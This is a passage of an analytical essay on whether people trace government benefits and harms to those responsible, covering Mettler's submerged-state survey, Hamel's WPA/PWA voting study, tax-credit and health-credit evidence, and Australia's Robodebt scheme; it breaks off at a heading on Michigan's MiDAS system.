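A deduction is also worth more to people who pay a higher tax rate. At 35%, the same $10,000 of interest would save $3,500. Many households save nothing, because the mortgage interest deduction helps only taxpayers whose listed expenses exceed the standard deduction, a fixed amount they can subtract instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforms to the Mortgage Interest Deduction with Revenue Estimates* shows that in 2025, taxpayers with incomes of $200,000 or more received 78% of the deduction's value, while those with incomes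 below $100,000 received about 3%. A program that distributed the same benefits by cheque would probably have trouble getting through Congress.

### Is a tax break a benefit?

Some of Mettler's readers reject the comparison. She told Marketplace that people email her about such provisions to say, "This is simply government taking less of my money." On this view, the $2,000 was always the couple's money, and ending the deduction would be a tax increase.

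The Supreme Court took a similar position in 2011, by five votes to four. Arizona gave a tax credit to people who donated to organisations that paid private school fees, and some of the money went to religious schools. Opponents sued, relying on a 1968 ruling that lets taxpayers challenge unconstitutional spending on religion. According to Williams, in *The Supreme Court Says Tax Expenditures Aren’t Government Spending*, the majority held that the opponents had no right to sue because a tax credit is not government spending. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the donations resulted from "the decisions of private taxpayers regarding their own funds" (Walsh, 2011). Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that cash grants and targeted tax breaks do the same thing, and that a government can easily substitute one for the other.

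Mettler answers that these provisions single people out. A general tax cut lets everyone keep more of their own money, but the mortgage deduction helps a homeowner and not a renter with the same income and housing costs. In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, Mettler argues that policymakers decided at some stage that people who behave in a particular way deserve special treatment, and chose to deliver it through the tax code. Some conservatives agree. Richard Burkhauser, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told Marketplace that the deduction helps people buy houses at the expense of those who rent. Senator Russell Long, who ran the Senate's tax-writing committee for 15 years, said of tax expenditures, "I've always known that what we're doing was giving government money away."

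This seems right for a provision as narrow as the mortgage deduction. Other cases are more doubtful, because what counts as special treatment depends on what counts as normal. The Treasury warns that its estimates depend crucially on the baseline tax system it chooses. If government taxed what people spend instead of what they earn, it would not tax anyone's savings. Someone who thinks that is the proper way to tax would not regard the tax exemption for retirement saving as special treatment.

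A homeowner can also be right, in ordinary English, to say that a tax deduction is not a government program, even if Mettler is right about the economics. This affects how to interpret her best-known evidence.

### The 2008 survey

In 2008, Cornell's Survey Research Institute interviewed a random national sample of 1,000 Americans, plus 200 extra young adults and 200 extra people from low-income households. The interviewers said that some people report having used a government social program and others report that they never have, then asked, "have you ever used a government social program, or not?" Mettler and Koch report that 57% said they had not.

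Later, the interviewers asked about 21 federal programs by name, with a description ready for anyone who hesitated. Only 4% of all respondents had used none of them. Of those who had said no at the start, about 95% had used at least one program and 58% had used four or more. They had used 3.8 programs on average, compared with 5.3 for those who had said yes. The researchers did not repeat the opening question after the list, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answer. The survey shows that people who deny using government social programs in general will still report using particular ones.

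The table gives the share of each program's users who had said no to the opening question.

| Program | How people receive it | Users who said they had never used a government social program |
|---|---|---|
| College savings accounts | Tax code | 64% |
| Employer health insurance | Tax code and employer | 64% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Tax code | 60% |
| Student loans | Often through a bank | 53% |
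| Earned Income Tax Credit, for low-paid workers | Tax code | 47% |
| Social Security pensions and survivors' benefits | Government payment | 44% |
| Unemployment insurance | Government payment | 43% |
| Medicare | Government or private insurer | 40% |
| Medicaid | Public health coverage | 28% |
| Food stamps | Government benefit for buying food | 25% |

Tax benefits are at the top of the table and aid for the poor is at the bottom, as Mettler expected. Mettler and Koch explain the middle by how much contact with government a program requires. People on food stamps must repeatedly prove that they still qualify, while Social Security recipients establish eligibility once and then receive payments automatically. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration also deliberately made Social Security resemble private insurance, by paying for it with a separate tax on wages and linking pensions to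 past earnings.

The individual rows are easy to over-interpret because the opening question was about any program. The 60% figure therefore does not mean that 60% of homeowners fail to recognise the mortgage deduction as government help. Some of the other 40% may have said yes because they remembered a spell on unemployment insurance. Food stamp recipients had often been on welfare or Medicaid too, which gave them several reasons to say yes. The three-point gap between the tax credit for low-paid workers and Social Security is also too small, in a survey of this size, to be strong evidence of a real difference.

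Hidden delivery cannot explain all the denials. Of those who said no, 35% had used only submerged benefits, but another 59% had used at least one program that Mettler and Koch classify as direct, such as Social Security, unemployment insurance or a federal college grant.

### Does program design predict the answer?

People who claim mortgage deductions differ in many ways from people who receive food stamps, and these differences might explain their answers. Mettler and Koch tried to deal with this in two stages. They first predicted how many of 13 direct programs each person had used, based on sex, race, ethnicity, education, year of birth and income, and made a separate prediction for eight submerged programs. They then tested whether the predicted numbers were related to saying yes, while controlling for political knowledge, ideology, party, opinion of welfare and use of Medicare.

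Each additional direct program multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.8, and each additional submerged program roughly halved them. For a person who otherwise had a 40% chance of saying yes, the chance would be about 55% with one more direct program and about 24% with one more submerged program.

Several of the other factors also predicted the answer:

- People who answered one of four questions about politics correctly had about a 30% chance of saying yes, and those who answered all four had a better than even chance.
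- The chance rose from 31% for extreme conservatives to 54% for extreme liberals who had used the same number of programs. Party made no significant difference once Mettler and Koch took ideology into account.
- It rose from about 35% for people with a very unfavourable opinion of welfare to 48% for those with a very favourable one.

People on Medicare were more likely to say that they had used a government program than otherwise similar people who were not on Medicare. This is surprising if you remember the man who told his congressman at a 2009 meeting in South Carolina to keep the government's hands off his Medicare.

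However, the test of program design is weaker than it appears. The second stage includes every characteristic from the first stage except income, so predicted program use adds information only through income. People with higher incomes use fewer direct programs and more submerged ones, so the two results reflect the same income pattern, and the two models fit the answers identically. They cannot show whether direct programs make people aware of government, submerged programs leave them unaware, or both.

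The method also assumes that income affects people's answers only through the programs they use. Mettler and Koch defend this by reporting that income was not a significant predictor when other versions of the model included it. They also point to the Earned Income Tax Credit and federal college grants, which go to people on modest incomes, but whose recipients are much more likely than food stamp recipients to deny having used a social program. These points are reasonable, but a prosperous person may still say no because "social program" sounds like something for the poor. An experiment that delivered the same benefit to similar people in different ways would give much clearer evidence.

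When an earlier version of the table circulated online, Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011) presented it as evidence of public ignorance. Mettler objected that she was not calling people ignorant, and blamed the design of the policies. Her later work with Koch suggests that this was too generous, since people who knew more about politics did noticeably better on the question. Policy design may still determine how difficult the question is.

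### What a "no" means

The acknowledgement gap is political scientists' term for the difference between using a government program and saying that one has used it. SoRelle and Shanks (2024), in *The policy acknowledgement gap*, sort the explanations for it into delivery, definition and desirability. The delivery explanation, which is Mettler's, is that people do not realise that a benefit comes from government. The definition explanation is that people know where the benefit comes from but do not think the phrase "government social program" covers it. The desirability explanation is that some people would rather not describe themselves as users of such programs, whether or not they know that they are.

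Suppose that three homeowners all claim the mortgage deduction and all tell an interviewer that they have never used a government social program. One credits a clever accountant for the low tax bill. Another knows that Congress created the deduction but thinks of social programs as help for poor people. The third suspects that the deduction counts but doesn't like to say so. All three would be part of the 57% who gave that answer, but only the first has failed to trace the benefit to government. The other two could vote against anyone who threatened to take it away.

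There is good evidence that definition matters. A quarter of food stamp recipients said no, though most of them must have known that food stamps come from government. Even official statisticians use narrow definitions. Gleckman's *How Many Americans Get Government Assistance?* criticised a Census Bureau report that found about one in five Americans receiving government benefits in 2012. The report counted programs for people on low incomes, and Gleckman argued that including tax subsidies would show that nearly everyone receives benefits. A homeowner who says no may be using much the same definition as the Census Bureau.

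People also answer differently when a question avoids the general phrase. Pew Research Center's *A Bipartisan Nation of Beneficiaries* (2012) covered the six best-known federal benefit programs and found that 57% of conservatives and 53% of liberals had received something from at least one. But in the Cornell survey, extreme conservatives were much less likely to say yes to the general question than extreme liberals with the same benefit history. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys covered different programs and conservatives tend to be older, but it suggests that ideology affects what people are willing to call a government program more than what they remember receiving. Similarly, American Compass' *Even among Republicans, few can identify major areas where they'd like government to do less* reports that 81% of Republicans call Social Security one of the nation's greatest achievements,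 while only 22% consider it welfare.

Mettler anticipated the problem with the phrase. The Cornell interviewers also asked whether people agreed that "Government has given me opportunities to improve my standard of living." Among people of the same income, education, age, race and sex, those who had used more direct programs were more likely to agree, while those who had used more tax expenditures were less likely to. This is probably better evidence for her theory than the headline figure, because the statement mentions neither programs nor welfare. It still doesn't rule out that people who already felt self-reliant were more inclined to save, buy houses and claim deductions.

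SoRelle and Shanks tested all three explanations with survey experiments and found support for more than one. They also found a partisan gap in acknowledgement across a variety of conditions, even with treatments designed to minimise it. If people overlooked government only because the delivery was obscure or the wording unclear, clearing up the confusion should have removed most of the gap.

Other recent work helps explain why it might persist. *Partisanship, Deservingness, and the Attitudinal Policy Feedback Process for Social Policy* (Faricy and Ellis, 2026) found that Republicans tend to attribute poverty to individual failings and to view people who receive benefits more negatively than Democrats do. People who think that way have a reason not to identify as recipients. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky Fink et al., 2026), based on four national survey experiments in 2024 and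 2025, found that perceived stigma varies considerably between programs and respondents. A question about benefits may therefore embarrass some respondents much more than others.

The partisan gap can be reconciled with Mettler and Koch's finding that party did not matter. They estimated party's effect after taking ideology into account, and the two overlap heavily. Americans have also sorted more thoroughly into a liberal party and a conservative one since 2008, so party may now reflect differences that ideology reflected then.

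### Who gains when people do not notice

For Mettler, the trouble with the submerged state is that some of those who profit from it see it very clearly. Estate agents, mortgage lenders and insurers know exactly which tax provisions bring them business, much as the shoemakers in the earlier example know about the tariff on shoes. In her 2010 article, she argued that these policies made particular industries more profitable, and that the industries used their growing political strength to protect the policies. The property industry's campaign contributions more than tripled between 1992 and 2008, from $43 million to $138 million after adjusting for inflation. Households with incomes of $100,000 or more, about the top 15%, received 69% of the benefit of the mortgage deduction in 2004. They also have a lot to lose, but in Mettler's account the industries do the lobbying.

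Most other people hear little about these policies. Mettler argues in *Why Americans Can't See Government* that citizens who do not know about them cannot criticise or reward the leaders responsible. People may also conclude that they got ahead without government help, and oppose spending on others.

A proposal in President Obama's first budget, in 2009, illustrates the politics Mettler describes. A high earner who gave $100 to a homeless shelter could save as much as $39 in tax, while a bus driver saved $28 at most. Obama proposed to limit the saving to $28 for everybody and spend the extra revenue, an estimated $267 billion over ten years, on health care reform. The same limit would have applied to mortgage interest. The National Association of Realtors said that reducing the mortgage deduction would hurt "all families", although the change affected only people on high incomes. Charities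 and foundations spent only two-thirds as much on lobbying as the property industry, but Mettler says they mobilised just as quickly and in some ways more effectively. Obama explained the arithmetic at a press conference, but leading Democrats in Congress distanced themselves from the proposal and Congress did not pass it.

People's reports of their own political activity fit this account, though not perfectly. Among voters in the Cornell survey, 21% of food stamp recipients said they had taken a candidate's position on the program into account, compared with 14% of those who claimed the mortgage deduction. No large organisation mobilises people on food stamps, so organisation cannot easily explain the difference, but need might. According to a footnote in Mettler and Koch, the average food stamp benefit was at most $1,728 a year and the average mortgage deduction was as high as $2,406, in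 2002 dollars. The smaller sum matters more to a family that needs it for groceries. Some homeowners evidently do know what government does for them, since 14% said they had considered a candidate's position on the deduction.

Acknowledging a program is also modestly linked to supporting government. People who said they had used a government social program were more likely to favour government health insurance and to oppose privatising Social Security. Both relationships weakened when Mettler and Koch controlled for ideology and party, and the link with support for guaranteeing health insurance even if taxes rose was no longer significant.

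Public views of a 2009 tax credit provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's definition of a social program. Obama's economic stimulus law included the Making Work Pay credit, which reduced income tax for 95% of working Americans. *Obama's forgotten triumphs* (2011), a Salon extract from Mettler's book, describes a poll taken a year later that asked whether the administration had raised or lowered taxes for most Americans. Only 12% knew that taxes had gone down, while 53% thought they had stayed the same and 24% that they had gone up. Some of those answers no doubt reflected dislike of Obama, but it is hard to see why most of his supporters would have denied a tax cut they had noticed.

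The industries that defend hidden benefits do not always win. In 2017 Congress nearly doubled the standard deduction over the objections of estate agents, which left many households with no reason to deduct their mortgage interest. The mortgage interest deduction cost $52.6 billion in 2025, about half the official estimates for 2011. Congress made this cut without abolishing the deduction, and most of the homeowners who stopped claiming it got a larger standard deduction instead.

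## Does hiding government's role change how people vote?

People can deny using a government program and still vote for the party that created it, so the acknowledgement gap, which concerns what people tell interviewers, doesn't directly test Arnold's theory about elections. Ideally, a researcher would test the theory by delivering the same benefit openly to some people and through a private company to others, then comparing their votes. Nobody can run that experiment on a national electorate, but the Roosevelt administration unintentionally came fairly close in the 1930s.

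### Two ways to pay for a job

The Works Progress Administration (WPA) and the Public Works Administration (PWA) were New Deal programs that reduced unemployment by building roads, schools and hospitals. Together they employed over 10 million people from 1933 to 1939, at a cost of $12 billion. Democrats in Congress overwhelmingly supported both programs and most Republicans opposed them, so a worker who knew that their job came from the New Deal would have known which party to credit.

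The programs differed in who did the hiring. Local relief agencies interviewed WPA applicants, and those they selected became federal employees, with pay cheques marked by the US Treasury. The PWA paid private construction firms, which hired and paid their own workers. Only 35% of PWA money went on wages at the building site. The rest bought materials, which helped pay people in steel mills and lumber yards, who had even less reason than the construction workers to connect their wages with the federal government. The PWA admitted in 1939 that workers making these materials "had no way of knowing that their wages were paid in PWA dollars".

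Hamel used this difference to test whether traceability affects votes. Both benefits were jobs and therefore highly visible, but only WPA workers could easily trace theirs to government.

### Comparing counties

Pollsters in the 1930s did not ask people whether they had worked for either program, so Hamel compared how voting changed over time in counties that received different amounts of money, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that two counties in the same state both voted 50% Democratic before the New Deal. Afterwards, the one that received a lot of WPA money votes 62% Democratic and the one that received little votes 60%. Hamel would attribute the extra two points to the WPA. Hamel did this for counties across the country, using five presidential elections before the spending (1916 to 1932) and three after it (1936 to 1944).

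The comparison is fair only if voting in the counties would have changed in the same way without the money. Their voting trends were similar before 1936, which makes this more plausible. But cities and places with high unemployment swung towards the Democrats in the 1930s, and they also tended to receive more money from both programs. Hamel's preferred models therefore compare counties in the same state that had similar levels of unemployment and similar urban, Black and foreign-born populations in 1930.

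In these models, WPA spending raised the Democratic vote. The models use the logarithm of spending per person (plus a dollar, to deal with zeros), so what matters is the proportional increase. A county at the 10th percentile received $10.34 per person and one at the 90th percentile received $89.47. The estimated effect of moving from one to the other is:

0.705 × ln(90.47 ÷ 11.34) = 1.46 percentage points

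The equivalent coefficient for the PWA was 0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The WPA effect appeared in 1940 and 1944 but not in 1936, perhaps because the program had only started in mid-1935.

### Did the two programs really differ?

A significant estimate for one program and an insignificant one for the other don't show that only the first won votes, because the difference between the two estimates may not be significant. For presidential voting across the whole country, Hamel reports a test of that difference only in models that leave out demographics. In those models, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two coefficients runs from 0.68 to 1.59, so the programs clearly differed. But the same models also show a significant positive effect for the PWA, and the claim that it had no effect depends on the models that include demographics.

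The published standard errors allow a rough test of the other models. Treating the two estimates as independent reproduces Hamel's interval exactly. That assumption is probably close to right, since county spending on the two programs was almost uncorrelated. The table gives the results, including one for governors' races from Hamel's *Supplementary Appendix for "Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects"* (2024).

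| Elections | Demographics included? | WPA coefficient | PWA coefficient | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 1916–44 | No | 1.68 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0.68 to 1.59 |
| President, 1916–44 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.06 to 1.24 |
| President, 1932–44 | Yes | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.52 | −0.08 to 1.13 |
| Governor, 1916–44 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.19 to 1.23 |
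| President, 1916–44, California schools only | Yes | 1.32 | 0.04 | 1.29 | −0.97 to 3.54 |

In the main model, the difference is barely significant. It is no longer significant when the comparison starts in 1932, which measures whether Roosevelt improved on his own first landslide. The governors' races provide firmer evidence and also suggest that the WPA helped Democrats generally, not only Roosevelt.

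The results are weaker in some other versions of the analysis. When Hamel divided counties into those with above-average and below-average spending, the estimates from 1932 onwards were 0.52 points for the WPA and 0.43 for the PWA, and neither was significant. When he divided counties into five groups, only the group with the most WPA money differed clearly from the group with the least.

The two coefficients also aren't directly comparable. The median county received $34 per person from the WPA but only $10 from the PWA, so a 10% increase meant over three times as much WPA money. Around those medians, the coefficients imply that an extra dollar per person raised the Democratic vote by about 0.020 points if it came from the WPA and 0.005 if it came from the PWA. But the interval for the PWA extends to about 0.026, so a PWA dollar may have won as many votes as a WPA dollar.

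### Other explanations for the WPA's votes

Hamel found no sign that WPA money revived local economies. A revival could have won the Democrats votes whether or not voters connected anyone's job to government. But bank deposits grew no faster in counties that received more WPA money, and retail sales and farm values, for which the data are patchier, did worse there if anything. The number of votes cast did not rise either, which suggests that the WPA changed people's minds and did not just bring new Democrats to the polls.

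The difference in the workers each program hired is harder to rule out as an explanation. About 95% of WPA workers came from the relief rolls and 77% were unskilled, while skilled workers earned 62% of the wages on PWA projects. A job may have meant more to someone with no other prospect of one, in which case the WPA would have won more votes than the PWA even if everyone had known who was paying.

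Hamel tried to reduce this difference by looking only at school construction in California, where research assistants sorted thousands of project records by hand. The WPA used more skilled labour on public buildings, so its workers there were more like the PWA's. The WPA coefficient was again much larger than the PWA coefficient, but California has only 58 counties, and Hamel reports that the difference between the two programs was not significant. The result is in the direction Arnold would expect, but it is weak evidence.

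Hamel also ran a placebo test on California projects that local sponsors proposed and the WPA rejected. These projects employed nobody, so they should not have won votes, and their estimated effect was small, at 0.19. But the standard error was 0.62, so the test can't rule out an effect nearly as large as that of the schools the WPA built, and it adds only a little support.

Finally, county results cannot show that WPA workers were the people who changed their votes; it may have been their neighbours. The problem is worse for the PWA because a bridge in California created jobs in Colorado and Pennsylvania steel mills, and any votes those jobs won would appear outside the county where the spending was recorded. Hamel repeated the analysis with an estimate of on-site wages, but he assumed they were 35% of PWA spending in every county, so the estimate adds no information about where the workers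 lived.

Hamel's study is good evidence that a traceable program can win votes, but weaker evidence that the PWA didn't win its share of votes because government's role was hidden. Hamel suggests that a change in how one program delivers its benefits would make a stronger test. The child tax credit is a candidate, because in 2021 the government temporarily sent it as monthly payments.

### A tax credit that won votes for a year

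If people don't attribute benefits delivered through the tax code to government, a politician who creates a tax credit should gain no electoral advantage from it. Rendleman and Yoder (2025) tested this in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders’ Electoral Fortunes?* using the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal benefit for low-paid workers. Many states have added their own version since the early 1990s, usually set as a percentage of the federal amount. The credit is part of what Mettler calls the submerged state, and Hamel cited a 2023 draft of the study as evidence against the importance of traceability.

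The published results are less of a challenge. Over the whole period, Rendleman and Yoder found no clear effect on the vote for the party of the governor who introduced the credit. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 2.9. They found a gain of 9.9 points one year after the credit began, but it disappeared in later years. That gain seemed to be concentrated where a Republican governor had introduced the credit and many people claimed it.

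A gain of 9.9 points is hard to explain by gratitude alone. If claimants cast 15% of the votes, two-thirds of them would have had to change sides to produce the whole gain, for a benefit worth at most about $225 a year in Louisiana in 2018. Most states elect a governor every four years, so the estimate for any one year also depends on the few states that voted then. The interval runs from 4.6 to 15.3 points, and the lower end seems more plausible.

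Surveys from 2008 to 2018 showed a smaller and steadier effect. After a state introduced a credit, approval of the governor rose by about five points on a 100-point scale among people whose income and family made them eligible. Their approval of the president and of House members did not rise, as we would expect if they were crediting the right politician. But approval of the governor also rose by about as much among people who could not claim the credit, although this estimate is less certain. Some voters may simply have liked that the governor helped low-paid workers, which they could do without tracing the policy's effects.

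Some states require that people be told about their eligibility for the federal credit. In those states, introducing a state credit raised approval of the governor among eligible people by about eight points, compared with one point elsewhere. Rendleman and Yoder take this as support for Arnold, since the notices make the benefit easier to trace. I am more cautious, because the estimated difference was just as large among ineligible people, who had no reason to receive a notice, although that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Something else about those states may have made their governors popular.

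These findings are mostly compatible with Hamel's. The tax code does not completely hide a benefit, especially a new one. The governor announces it, newspapers report it, and in most states a family whose credit exceeds its tax bill receives the difference as a payment. By contrast, a worker in a steel mill that supplied the PWA got an ordinary wage from an ordinary employer. Rendleman and Yoder suggest that a credit may win votes at first and become submerged later, as people get used to it and tax preparers come between them and the government. This would also explain why Mettler found so little recognition when she asked people about long-established programs.

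The WPA's effect persisted in 1944, after the program had ended, while the tax credit's effect lasted about a year. People may remember a job that supported their family through the Depression longer than a slightly larger refund, so the size of the benefit could explain the difference just as well as traceability can.

### Farmers who know where the cheque comes from

Mettler also argued that people who don't see what government does for them are less likely to support it. American farmers are a good test because the Department of Agriculture pays them directly, so they can hardly mistake the source. In *Does Receiving Government Assistance Shape Political Attitudes?* (2022), Anzia, Jares and Malhotra surveyed 1,072 farmers and matched their answers to payment records, so the study didn't rely on farmers to remember and report what they had received.

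Farmers who had received more money did not have a more positive view of government, on an index of 14 questions about its helpfulness and proper role. This was true of all three programs in the study. Views of the programs themselves varied:

- The Market Facilitation Program compensated farmers for the foreign tariffs that followed President Trump's trade war. Recipients' support for it was seven points higher on a 100-point scale. Nearly all of the difference came from moderates and liberals, since conservatives liked the program whether or not it had paid them.
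- Payments under the main crop subsidies, which Congress renegotiates every few years, were unrelated to support for them.
- Farmers who received more from a long-standing conservation program, which pays them to leave land unplanted, supported it more.

The survey also included an experiment in which some farmers saw a table of their own crop subsidies for the previous five years and others saw their conservation payments. Neither reminder made farmers more favourable to the program it described. But approval of Trump, then president, rose by 6.6 points among those reminded of crop subsidies and 5.7 points among those reminded of conservation payments. Congress had set up both programs before he took office, the crop subsidies in 2014 under President Obama and the conservation program in 1985 under President Reagan. Farmers who connected the money to government apparently credited whoever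 was in office.

This weakens the hope that making benefits more visible would make people think better of government. A farmer can know who sent a cheque and still regard it as compensation for damage that government did, which the trade war payments partly were. But only 2.4% of the farmers invited took part, and all of them had received substantial payments, so the study mostly compares people who got a lot with people who got less. Farmers who distrust government might have distrusted it even more without the money.

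### Are losses easier to trace than gains?

The studies so far are about benefits, while Weaver's account of blame avoidance is about losses. People have more reason to ask who caused a loss than who provided a benefit, and they can compare the loss with an earlier record, such as last year's bill.

The expiry of the enhanced health insurance credits at the end of 2025 tests whether hiding government's role changes how people vote. The credits reduce premiums for people who buy private insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. They are thoroughly submerged because they are part of the tax code and the money usually goes straight to the insurer, so a customer may see only a lower monthly bill. Congress increased the credits in 2021 and let the increase lapse after a long government shutdown over whether to extend it.

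People noticed when their marketplace insurance costs rose. In February and March 2026, the health research organisation KFF re-interviewed 1,117 people who had held marketplace insurance the year before. According to KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026), 80% of those who still had marketplace insurance said their costs had gone up, and 51% said they were a lot higher. Of the whole group, 9% had become uninsured. By comparison, only 12% of Americans knew that their taxes had gone down after the 2009 tax credit.

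Most also blamed the party in power, but they had largely decided whom to blame before the loss. In autumn 2025, KFF asked adults who wanted the credits extended whom they would blame if Congress failed to extend them. Of these, 39% said Trump, 37% congressional Republicans and 22% congressional Democrats. Among all adults, including those happy for the credits to end, KFF found during the shutdown that 28% would mostly blame Trump and 28% congressional Republicans, or 56% together.

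In early 2026, after the credits had expired, two-thirds of respondents to another KFF poll said Congress had done the wrong thing. Of those, 80% mostly blamed Trump or congressional Republicans, the Missoula Current reported. That is about 53% of all respondents. Among people who had held marketplace insurance, the figure was 62%. The questions and samples differ, so small gaps mean little, but blame barely changed once the credits expired, and the people affected were only somewhat more likely than the public to blame Republicans. People had probably decided whom to blame mostly from the shutdown and their party loyalties, before their insurance bills arrived.

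The answers changed when KFF asked who was to blame for people's own higher costs rather than for the expiry. Insurance companies came first, with 70% saying they deserved a lot of blame, followed by congressional Republicans (54%), Trump (53%), drug companies (52%) and congressional Democrats (34%). People could blame several groups, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. However, KFF's own analysis found that the failure to extend the credits was the main cause of the increases. Many people who knew that Congress had ended a subsidy evidently still blamed the insurer for their own bill, as Arnold would expect when a private company stands between government and the customer.

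Partisanship also shaped the answers. Among people with higher costs, 83% of Democrats put a lot of blame on Trump, while 60% of Republicans put a lot on Democrats in Congress. Still, about three in ten Republicans in the survey mostly blamed their own side for the expiry.

It is hard to tell whether people were better at tracing the premium increase because it was a loss. Premiums jumped on a set date after months of publicity, and for many families the increase was far larger than the 2009 tax cut. The slow fall in the value of the minimum wage is also a loss, but hardly anyone traces it to Congress. A fairer comparison would be with how many of the same people credited anyone when Congress made their premiums cheaper in 2021. I suspect that being a loss helps, mainly because it gives opponents a reason to explain what happened, but that a sudden change and a known date matter at least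 as much.

### From blame to votes

People who blame a politician in a survey may still vote the same way. In KFF's survey of people who had held marketplace insurance, 49% of registered voters said that health costs would have a major impact on which party they supported in the midterms. The share was 70% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans. Most of those Democrats would presumably have voted for Democrats anyway, so their answers are better evidence of how strongly they felt than of whether health costs changed how they would vote.

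Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. According to KFF's *Midterm Voters Give Democrats a Big Advantage to Handle Health Care* (2026), voters preferred them over Republicans on health care by 19 points. That fits the idea that the expiry hurt Republicans, but voters had many other reasons to vote against them. About three-quarters described the economy as not good or poor, according to ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) cites another survey, covering all 50 states, which found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump. The Medicaid work requirement can explain little of the result, because most states had not yet begun to enforce it.

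Researchers could isolate the effect of the credits by using Hamel's method to test whether Republicans lost more ground in counties where more people had received the credits. They would need to compare counties within the same state, because marketplace insurance is especially common in states such as Florida and Texas that never expanded Medicaid, and those states differ politically from the rest. Even then, a larger swing would show only that Republicans lost votes because people lost the credits, not whether voters had traced the increase in their premiums to Congress or had simply turned against the party in power when their bills went up.

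## Have people traced the harms of automated government decisions to those responsible?

When Congress let the insurance credits lapse, everyone could see that a legislature had made a choice. When a computer produces thousands of individual decisions, it adds a step between the government's choice and its effects. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan each used computers to help decide who had wrongly received public money, and each demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. Inquiries and courts have since made the records public, so we can compare the dates of the original decision, the harm and the official explanation with the dates of elections.

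Australia's system divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, Michigan's followed branching rules, and the Dutch one gave applications a statistical risk score. None was a modern AI agent, but all three took over judgments that officials used to make about individual people.

### Robodebt

For years, Australia's social security agency had compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients declared. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files annually and asked employers for details before claiming money back. In early 2015, officials proposed automating most of this work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reconstructed what followed, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Ministers were told in a February 12 minute that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed the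 minute eight days later and agreed that officials should work on the legal change. But by March 3, the draft for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and did not mention the method of calculation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a cabinet committee approved the plan on March 25 as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

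The method was income averaging. The law based each payment on what a person had earned in that fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system spreads the earnings over all 26 fortnights:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

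The student now appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when the true figure was zero. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the apparent overpayment is:

13 × 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = 5,850

The agency could add a 10% penalty, even though everything the student had declared was true. People could avoid averaging by supplying proof of what they earned each fortnight. But the agency was asking about income from up to five years earlier, and it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

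The online system went into full operation in September 2016 and soon sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files staff had once reviewed in a year. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The common cause was public knowledge by December, about three months after the launch. By then the newspapers were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister explaining the error.

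The government took almost three more years to concede the point. The royal commission describes how officials delayed that admission. They misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited that report against critics. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the agency ignored their wider implications. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody asked the firm to finish it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

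A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019, when a court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled other debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. According to InQld (2023), the scheme cost $971 million and saved only $406 million.

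### Who was responsible for Robodebt?

The approval chain is unusually well documented, with a dated signature near the start, but official bodies have disagreed about what the signature meant. The royal commission concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission also criticised later ministers, accusing Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism and saying Christian Porter should at least have asked to see any legal advice the department held.

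The commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily reported that the chapter became public only in March 2026, after the federal election of May 2025. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, it reconsidered only after hundreds of complaints and a finding that its commissioner had a conflict of interest. It eventually found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

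It cleared the other four, including Morrison, who it said was entitled to rely on departmental advice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled cabinet. But political responsibility is much broader than corruption, and a voter can accept that a minister acted honestly and still hold him responsible for approving a scheme whose paperwork warned of a legal problem. By the time of this finding, Morrison, Tudge, Porter and two other ministers who had handled the scheme, Marise Payne and Stuart Robert, had all left parliament, so voters could no longer remove them.

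The public service held its own inquiry in the meantime. The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) reports that the inquiry found 97 breaches of the code of conduct by 12 current and former officials. The inquiry publicly named only two of them, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renee Leon.

### MiDAS

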